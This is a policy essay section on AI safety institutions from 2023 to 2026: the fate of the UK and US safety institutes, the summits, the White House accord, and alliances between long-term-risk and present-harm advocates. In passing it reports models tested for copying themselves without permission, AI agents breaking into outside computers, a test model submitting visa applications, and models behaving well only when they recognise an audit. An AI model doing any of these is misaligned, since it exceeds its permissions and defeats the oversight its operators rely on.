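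The work on advanced AI continued under the new name. Hogarth remained chair, and researchers kept developing Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund, initially of about £15 million, for research on AI alignment. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, drew on tests of more than 30 models. One set of tests, closely related to the fears of the people Hogarth first hired, measured skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. In simplified settings, the best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

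Labour had also taken over from the Conservatives in July 2024. That December, Leicht called Britain an exception because the new government seemed to be keeping most of its predecessor's commitments on safety. The security officials on the original board probably helped, since they gave the institute supporters who did not depend on Sunak. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests a further reason, which is that monitoring what AI can do also helps a government that mainly cares about innovation or foreign threats. Such a government can value the institute's work without sharing the motive behind it.

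The American institute had a similar purpose and some similar staff, but it has fared much worse. Congress never established it in law. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon afterwards. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its main tasks became helping American companies to test their models voluntarily, assessing foreign models, and examining risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

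Much of the centre survived at first. It stayed in NIST, kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September 2025 published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It declined more steeply in 2026. The Associated Press found in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

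It is also known as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump wants officials to call AI "super intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention, which it needs.

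Some technical work continues. In February 2025, before Lutnick's changes, the institute agreed to develop tests with the company Scale AI. FedScoop reports in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, appeared in autumn 2026. The questions concern procedures that a chemist could use to make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tried them on about 30 models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The institute's founders wanted this kind of measurement, but a small centre that relies on a private partner to make its tests has less control over what it measures.

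Both institutes began in the same week with a voluntary, analytical mandate, so those choices cannot explain why one prospered. Money and political ownership seem more important. The British institute had a large budget and support from both main parties, while the American one had little money and was associated by its opponents with Biden's order. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they fit the earlier suggestion that capacity is the easiest founding choice to reverse.

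The theme of the AI summits moved further from catastrophic risk at almost every meeting. The Seoul summit of May 2024 gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was named the AI Action Summit, and Whittlestone recalls that the US vice president, JD Vance, told it, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The Delhi meeting a year later was called the AI Impact Summit, and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

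The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. The United States objected to excessive regulation, while Britain complained partly that the text did too little about national security. Britain had hosted the first summit, but it could no longer get what it wanted from these meetings.

The products of the early summits have lasted better than their agenda. The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley, and Bengio's team has published an edition before each later summit. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks defining intolerable risks from their models, and most leading developers have since done so. Governments also agreed there to connect their institutes in an international network. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety",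 but they still compare testing methods.

A summit has no staff or charter, so a host government can rewrite the agenda in a year. It is harder to undo a report that has its own writers, or a promise that a company has already organised its work around.

France and Canada wanted the Global Partnership on AI to give governments independent expert advice. It had a working group on responsible AI that Bengio co-chaired, support centres in Montreal and Paris, and a small secretariat inside the OECD. But its work overlapped with the OECD's own AI work, and in July 2024 the members of both agreed to combine them. The OECD was best placed to absorb the partnership because it had housed the secretariat from the start. The merged programme kept the Global Partnership's name and let members from outside the OECD take part on an equal footing, which mattered to countries such as India. However, the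 partnership lost its separate council and expert groups, which had been the reason for founding a new body.

| Body | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Name; work on bias and free speech | Chair, testing methods, research on alignment and self-copying |
| US institute | Two new names, mandate, leadership, publication of results | Place in NIST, some test development |
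| AI summits | Theme, from safety to action to impact | International AI Safety Report, company frameworks, network of institutes |
| Global Partnership | Separate council and expert groups | Name, countries outside the OECD as members |

In nearly every case, the name changed first, and the new name was a poor guide to what else would change. Anyone judging the British institute by its new name in 2025 would have expected less work on loss of control than it went on to do. In the American case, the vacant director's post and the halt to publication were more informative than the name.

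### Was the window after ChatGPT too small?

Leicht weighed the gains and losses in December 2024, before most of these changes. He argued that the policy window that opened after ChatGPT's release had been too small for what people hoped to achieve. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Biden's order was likely to be revoked. The EU had passed its AI Act, but doing so had used up much goodwill, and France had turned against safety rules.

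He attributes this partly to timing. Advocates asked for rules against abilities that models did not yet have, such as helping with a large cyberattack or escaping human control. Companies would have felt the paperwork immediately, while nobody would have seen the disaster the rules prevented. To justify such rules, advocates also had to describe frightening scenarios, which officials remembered without the caveats. So when early studies found that existing models gave limited help to anyone making a pathogen, the people who had stressed that danger lost credibility.

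The campaigns also left advocates with some awkward allies, and their opponents were now organised. In Europe, advocates had wanted rules for general-purpose models but ended up defending an entire law that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, Leicht expected the opponents of SB 1047 to mobilise faster next time because they now knew each other. He thought advocates would have been wiser to use the first window of opportunity to build, fund and protect the safety institutes, and to leave binding rules until the dangers were easier to see.

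Later events have been mixed for this argument, and California is the clearest case against it. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, the governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 was a weaker bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and drew on a report by an expert group that the governor had convened when he vetoed SB 1047. Freitas-Groff found that other failed measures often passed later in a weaker form, so the defeat of SB 1047 may have been a step towards a law. Other states followed, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of state laws on transparency and incident reporting, with compulsory safety audits in Illinois.

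The EU's rules for general-purpose models have also done better than Leicht expected, since their main duties survived the Omnibus amendments and the Commission can now enforce them. But the American institute, an example of what he recommended, has lost most of its capacity. He foresaw that danger and blamed advocates for tying the institute to a contentious order. Still, nobody has shown that an institute founded more quietly would have kept its budget under an administration that disliked its purpose.

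Attention returned in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. By autumn the White House had a task force and a voluntary agreement with six companies, and more than two dozen members of the House had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to help write bills and to investigate when an AI system malfunctions. Lau and colleagues also cite a November exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The poll probably overstates concern about dangerous models, since the question also covered data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices.

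This attention counts against the idea that advocates had used up their one chance. It also confirms Leicht's claim that moderate harms would eventually draw attention without any campaign. If so, the early campaigns can take little credit for the new opportunity, though they may deserve some for the proposals that were ready when it came. External audits, for example, were in FLI's 2022 proposals for the AI Act and now appear in state laws and the White House agreement.

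The most important test, comprehensive safety legislation, is still to come. Leicht doubted that the early campaigns had made such legislation much more likely by about 2028. One candidate, the FRONTIER Act, is now before Congress. Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. A few years ago, almost only people with a long-term risk perspective used that phrase. But Trahan's Republican co-author has not accepted her changes, and Trump could veto the bill even if both houses pass it.

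Leicht concedes that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. The incidents of 2026 suggest that at least some warnings do come early. Whittlestone recommends drafting rules for the next incident now, even if no government would accept them today, and meanwhile looking for measures that also serve other political aims. The US institute could have been the obvious source of such drafts in 2026, but by August Congress was asking why it had gone silent.

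### Bodies still taking shape in late 2026

The American government has instead put new arrangements on top of the weakened centre, and officials and companies are settling their terms now.

On 29 September 2026 executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, it has four layers: a company adopts internal controls to monitor its models, sets up a team to check that the controls work, hires an independent external auditor, and has an independent committee of its board oversee both. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. None of this has legal force, and the text only suggests that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

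CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with the government on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the company that pays the auditor will have helped write those standards.

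American accountants largely policed their own audits until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a public board to set auditing standards and inspect the auditors. The accord has no equivalent board. The nearest thing so far is in California, where, according to Crowell & Moring, the governor signed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors. For people worried about loss of control, the auditing standards are probably the best thing to try to influence over the next two months, because an auditor who checks only whether controls exist would miss a model that behaves well because it recognises the audit.

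The official overseer of the accord is part of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Emil Michael, a defence official; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to be a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of them comes from AI safety research.

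El Cronista noted in *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* that Trump did not say what legal authority the task force had when he announced it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends on 12 February 2027, after the companies' deadline for writing their own minimum standards, so unless the task force reports early, the companies will have set those standards before the government states its concerns.

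Even so, the work programme gives people with a long-term risk perspective more than they might have expected from a president who has called warnings about AI a hoax. The task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Michael is building a system for developers to give early warning of security breaches and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), for *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned companies against reporting such incidents late.

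According to a White House account cited by Stan, nobody discussed new laws or rules at the first meeting. Trump has ruled out federal regulation. The Justice Department's own task force is to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. So senior political appointees are setting the terms, in talks with the companies. But Trump also told the Super Intelligence Force to deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, which gives outsiders a reason to ask for a meeting before February. They may find it easier to influence the science advisers' report, since the advisers need evidence and have a defined question about control.

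On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and asked officials to draft a legal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopts a definition that covers both spam filters and machines far more capable than people, legislators who want special rules for the latter will need another term for them.

The dialogue between the United States and China is the newest of these bodies and has the least structure. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

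US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has done the most to explain its purpose. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, a subject the UN has excluded from its own panel's remit.

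It is uncertain how much the two leaders agreed to. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second phrase would leave many smaller decisions to machines. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. At the same summit, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

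Earlier talks between the United States and China give some reason for caution. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but held no second round under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement remains a precedent that further talks might have built on.

Outside experts have no announced role in the new dialogue, but they have their own channels, as nuclear scientists did with the Pugwash conferences. Since 2023, Bengio, Stuart Russell and leading Chinese computer scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements on which AI abilities governments should treat as red lines. Officials who need a shared list of what to test could start with the red lines in those statements. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami,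 but neither government has yet said who will run the incident channel or what counts as an incident.

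## Alliances with people who work on present harms, and the objections

Campaigners in the same country also disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Someone who fears losing control of advanced AI thinks first of a model that breaks out of a test environment, while someone who works on discrimination thinks of a hiring tool that rejects older applicants. Both want companies to report such failures. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas argued that people like these should work together on policy without first settling which danger is worse.

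### Agreeing on the policy but not the reason

Stix and Maas call this an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. The American scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in constitutional law in the 1990s. A standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose drafters had incompatible views about where rights come from but agreed on a list of them.

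Stix and Maas set two conditions for using such an agreement. The parties must be unlikely to resolve their disagreement soon, and they must share an urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas think AI policy meets both conditions, though they admit that others may dispute the urgency.

They suggest several policies that both sides could support. Limits on surveillance and manipulation would protect people's autonomy today and make it harder for a future government to use AI to impose its values permanently. Measures against disinformation would help current elections and better prepare society for a later crisis. Rules on military AI and norms about publishing research that others could misuse also appeal to both sides.

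The proposal assumes that experts have much more influence when they present a united front. Stix and Maas fear that officials who see experts quarrel in public will treat them as rival interest groups and discount them all. This is plausible, but their evidence is three short historical examples, chosen as illustrations. The nanotechnologists they describe as divided were arguing about whether a machine could work, and agreeing on policy would not have settled that. The opponents of missile defence are a better example, since they wanted the same treaty for different reasons.

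The remaining example is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining genes from different organisms. They could agree partly because the organisers kept to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Even so, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings in 1976 and temporarily halted some of the experiments.

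### Where an agreement on incidents and audits would break

Suppose both sides campaign for a law that requires companies to report serious AI incidents. Their typical preferences might look like this, although many people want some of each.

| | Worried about advanced AI | Working on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Escapes from test environments, deception, near misses inside a company | Discrimination, fraud, dangerous advice to children |
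| Who reports | Developers of the largest models | Also employers, hospitals and police forces that use AI |
| Who reads the reports | Officials, some in secret | The public, especially the people affected |
| What follows | A technical fix or a halt to deployment | Compensation and a right to complain |

People who work on present harms and people who work on long-term risk could both support a law that covers "serious incidents", but they would disagree once an agency had to apply it. For example, the agency might receive 2,000 reports of everyday harm and 20 of near misses a year, and be able to investigate 100. If it picks cases at random, it will investigate about one near miss. If it investigates all the near misses first, it will have time for only 80 everyday cases, or 4% of them. Stix and Maas foresaw this kind of problem and advised allies to agree on specific policies instead of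 broad principles. In this example, the allies would need to agree on definitions, and probably on separate staff for each kind of report.

Something similar happened in the EU, where FLI and digital rights groups both helped to win duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Experts then wrote the details in the Code of Practice, which was stricter about loss of control than about fundamental rights and so did more for FLI than for the rights groups.

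Independent audits are now the main test of such alliances in the United States. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo named disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as measures that both large developers and safety advocates support. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, contains all three.

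The bill covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said it focuses on "only the handful of companies" at the frontier, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. This narrow scope suits people worried about catastrophe but does little for those whose complaint is about a small firm's recruitment software.

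Supporters of audits also disagree about who should do them. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a conservative commentator who writes as amuse explains that large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is adequate. Amuse worries that a few licensed assessors could keep new companies out. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

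The deepest split is over what to give up in exchange for the audits. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the same three areas of transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lawyers call this preemption. Someone who mainly wants national audits of the largest models may accept it, but a privacy group that has won stronger rules in one state and hopes to win them in others could end up worse off overall.

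### Joint campaigns from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru and three of her collaborators on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models replied that the letter ignored harms companies were already causing, but they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media. The same spring Gebru backed duties for general-purpose AI in Europe, which FLI also wanted. The two sides could pursue the same policy separately even when they could not share a letter, because a shared letter would have required them to agree on the reasons for the policy.

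Their most striking joint success was blocking a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Child-safety groups, unions and AI safety advocates had all opposed the ban. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, thinks this coalition was easy to assemble because the ban threatened the laws each group cared about most. He expected it to split over specific proposals, since a union has no particular reason to support tests for loss of control when it could ask for a law about jobs.

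The next test came in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Obernolte and Trahan. It required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year but froze state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also criticised the draft, for doing too little about advanced AI. The two sides again opposed the same text for different reasons, although the audits might have won safety advocates over.

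By autumn, progressive groups had joined Guardrails Action, an AI safety group, in pressing politicians to commit to safety regulation. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, describes a letter in which Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not.

In November the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope while states keep the power to protect consumers, workers and children, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. The governors' AI council also wants independent evaluations or audits of frontier models, and reports of serious incidents, according to a post reproduced in Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

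Trahan's plan to override only weaker state laws would allow a similar bargain. But Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A state might require more than federal law on training data but less on security, and the allies would have to argue over which matters more. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Republican state legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate all agreed at a December debate that AI needs more oversight, but disagreed about preemption.

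### Does talk of extreme risk distract from present harms?

Many people who work on present harms do not want such an alliance, because they think warnings about extinction make their own work harder. Officials have limited time, and a company with a biased product may prefer to discuss a hypothetical catastrophe. The editors of *Nature* took this side in 2023, in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

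*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested part of this claim. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

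Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is some evidence of distraction, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the rating instead rose by a small, statistically insignificant 0.11 points. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

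The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", and quotes Hoes announcing the result almost as flatly. She was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The more careful wording is justified because the survey measured concern. People can become more concerned about two things at once, but a committee has to divide its limited meeting time between them. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines and did not have to give up anything they cared about, whereas committee members trade one clause for another over months, and lobbyists encourage some of the trades.

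The evidence from actual bodies is mixed. The EU's expert group set aside long-term concerns, and its guidelines dealt mainly with present problems. Britain's institute stopped working on bias but kept testing whether models could copy themselves, although the minister presented the change as a shift towards security and crime. A direct test would compare the meeting time, staff and money a body gave to present harms before and after it took up extreme risks.

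### AlgorithmWatch and the arithmetic of the future

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, objects to both the reasoning behind the long-term perspective and the attention it gets. In the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. But they argue that treating superintelligence as inevitable presents a political choice as a fact, so citizens discuss how to control it instead of what kinds of AI they want and who should answer for the harm AI does.

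They also criticise longtermist calculations of expected value, which multiply the size of a benefit by its probability. Suppose that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that $10^{16}$ people might otherwise live in the future. Its expected benefit is

$$10^{-6}\times10^{16}=10^{10}$$

or ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Almost nothing that helps only living people could compete. But if the project lowers the chance by only one in a trillion, the answer falls to 10,000 lives, and nobody can measure which figure is right. Loi and colleagues call this false precision. They add that such sums have no natural place for human dignity, or for rights that nobody may violate for the sake of a larger benefit.

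The usual reply is that the case for acting does not depend on counting future generations. If a catastrophe could kill most of the eight billion people now alive, lowering its chance by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation. That benefit is large, but it does not automatically outweigh everything else a government could do. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely within decades can therefore argue for tests and audits on the same grounds as for fire regulations.

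Loi and colleagues also say that longtermists focus on risks that do not threaten companies' profits. That claim is hard to reconcile with companies' strong opposition to rules for general-purpose AI in Europe. It is more plausible in the United States, where OpenAI's lobbyists now support provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to a *Washington Examiner* report that amuse cites.

But the part of the critique most serious for Stix and Maas's proposal concerns trust. Loi and colleagues think real dialogue is impossible while one side uses a method that always ranks its own concern first. An incompletely theorized agreement is meant to avoid the dispute over ranking, and it can as long as the allies never have to choose between their aims. Once they do, an ally who believes preventing extinction outweighs everything else has a reason to give up protections the other side wants in exchange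 for even a slightly better safety rule.

Leicht recommended such a trade before the 2026 elections. Safety advocates would accept preemption of state laws on a fairly wide range of AI issues in return for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models. He advised them to keep the usual provisions on current harms out of the deal, which he sees as a compromise with the industry that would protect safety policy from a worse political climate. An organisation that works on discrimination would see its allies trading away the protections it works for. Safety advocates who want a lasting alliance could publicly commit to opposing such a trade, and accept that they may not get a federal law as a result.

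### A small network without a mandate

Most people with a long-term risk perspective in AI policy hold no elected office, and a few rich donors pay for much of their work. Loi and colleagues point to funded fellows in Congress as one channel of influence. In October 2023, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, made a similar complaint that the Bletchley summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

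Critics on the right make a related point about competence. *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024) describes about a dozen meetings with people from this network, only one of whom knew that AI regulation could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Rinehart regards them as a new single-issue interest group with little policy experience. His meetings were not a representative sample, but his account fits the early community's shortage of people with policy skills.

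One reply is that no lobby has a mandate. Industry associations and human rights groups are unelected too, and elected politicians pass the laws. Another is that the public broadly supports regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll of November 2026 said AI would do society more harm than good.

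That poll gives legislators a reason to regulate AI, but it does not show that voters share the long-term community's priorities. Many voters dislike data centres or fear for their jobs, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments consistently judged immediate harms more likely. Safety advocates who cite public anger to argue for a rule on self-improving models are using support that voters gave for something else. The objection is also stronger for closed expert groups than for legislation, because legislators at least have to vote in public.

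### African governments and rules that others wrote

Early rules can also disadvantage people who had no part in making them. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* examines 35 speeches and statements that ten African governments and the African Union made between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. Every strategy puts heavy emphasis on economic development. The essay rates six of the thirteen national strategies low on safety and only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, high. When governments discuss risk, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

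Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. If that network decides what safety tests should measure, other African governments may end up with tests that do not work well in their languages or with their infrastructure. The standard list of severe risks may also leave out dependence on foreign companies, which concerns many of these governments more than a model escaping its developers' control. If people focused on long-term risk succeed in setting definitions early, they would make both problems worse.

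The essay urges African governments to join the safety forums now and to pay more attention to the long-term dangers of advanced AI, rather than concluding that others should wait. This advice comes partly from the long-term community itself, since the essay's two authors thank attendees of an effective altruism conference for inspiring some of their thinking. Governments short of money for hospitals and electricity may disagree about what is urgent. The ratings also reflect how officials talk about AI, which can differ from what they do.

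Waiting would not help African governments much, because companies would then set the terms by selling their products. It seems better for early rules to include a review clause that names the questions they leave out, as the climate agreement did for the island states, and for forums to give latecomers votes. African countries hold 54 of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly, which sets the terms of the UN's AI panel, but they have almost no voice in the network of institutes. Early entrants who care about this objection therefore have a reason to put up with the UN's slower procedures.

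### The campaign money of 2025 and 2026

Safety advocates also face opponents who want fewer rules of any kind. In August 2025, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the network followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a huge fund to punish candidates who opposed its preferred rules and reward allies in both parties. A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stricter regulation. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

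NDTV Profit gives these figures for the 2026 campaign. Public First's total is self-reported, and two of the races involving Leading the Future were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
| Total spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

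The success rates mean little, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. The most important race was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost in June. His supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did, so money alone cannot explain his defeat, even though the loss looks like a warning to other legislators.

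The victory also hurt the winners. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and another prominent donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the group. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Democrats did well across the country for other reasons too, so it is hard to say how many seats candidates lost because of the industry's money.

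Candidates may also ignore their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

None of this means the opposition has failed. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign. It also has an easier task than its opponents. A federal bill must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A group that wants no law, or a weak one, only has to win at one of these points.

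### Public campaigns or quiet expert work

Safety advocates disagree about whether to seek public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture how the danger would affect them. Their evidence suggests that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. An alliance with people who work on present harms would therefore help safety advocates reach the public.

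Leicht thought this strategy would defeat itself. He thought legislators would respond to public worry about jobs and children with laws on those subjects, and would cut a clause on frontier models as soon as it threatened the rest of a bill. He expected Leading the Future to target such clauses because few voters would miss them. He also feared that groups with more popular causes would stop inviting safety advocates to meetings, to avoid drawing industry spending against themselves. He proposed negotiating quietly with the industry before the midterms instead, while experts on both sides still had influence.

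So far, events have not gone the way Leicht feared. Public concern about jobs grew, as he predicted, and data centres became another target, but frontier safety stayed on the agenda. Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Trahan's proposals for the FRONTIER Act became stricter on frontier models after the election. The security incidents of summer 2026 probably helped, since they showed a technical danger to people who had never read about it. Leicht could reply that Congress had still passed no such law by early December, and that the two networks had spent over $100 million on a fight he wanted to avoid.

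Quiet work also has a drawback that he mentions only as a tactical problem. He suggests that organisations with close allies could voice mild reservations in public while privately telling congressional offices that they would not fight a deal. That might get a bill passed, but it would confirm critics' complaints about an unaccountable network, and the allies would probably find out.

The two approaches can also complement each other. Most voters will never read the definition of an incident, so specialists have to draft it, but officials have little reason to adopt a strict one unless they could lose votes by ignoring it. Problems arise when negotiators offer specialists something the public campaign did not ask for. That could happen in the next Congress if supporters of the FRONTIER Act need Republican votes in the Senate and can get them only with a bill that keeps the audits but overrides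 the stronger state laws.
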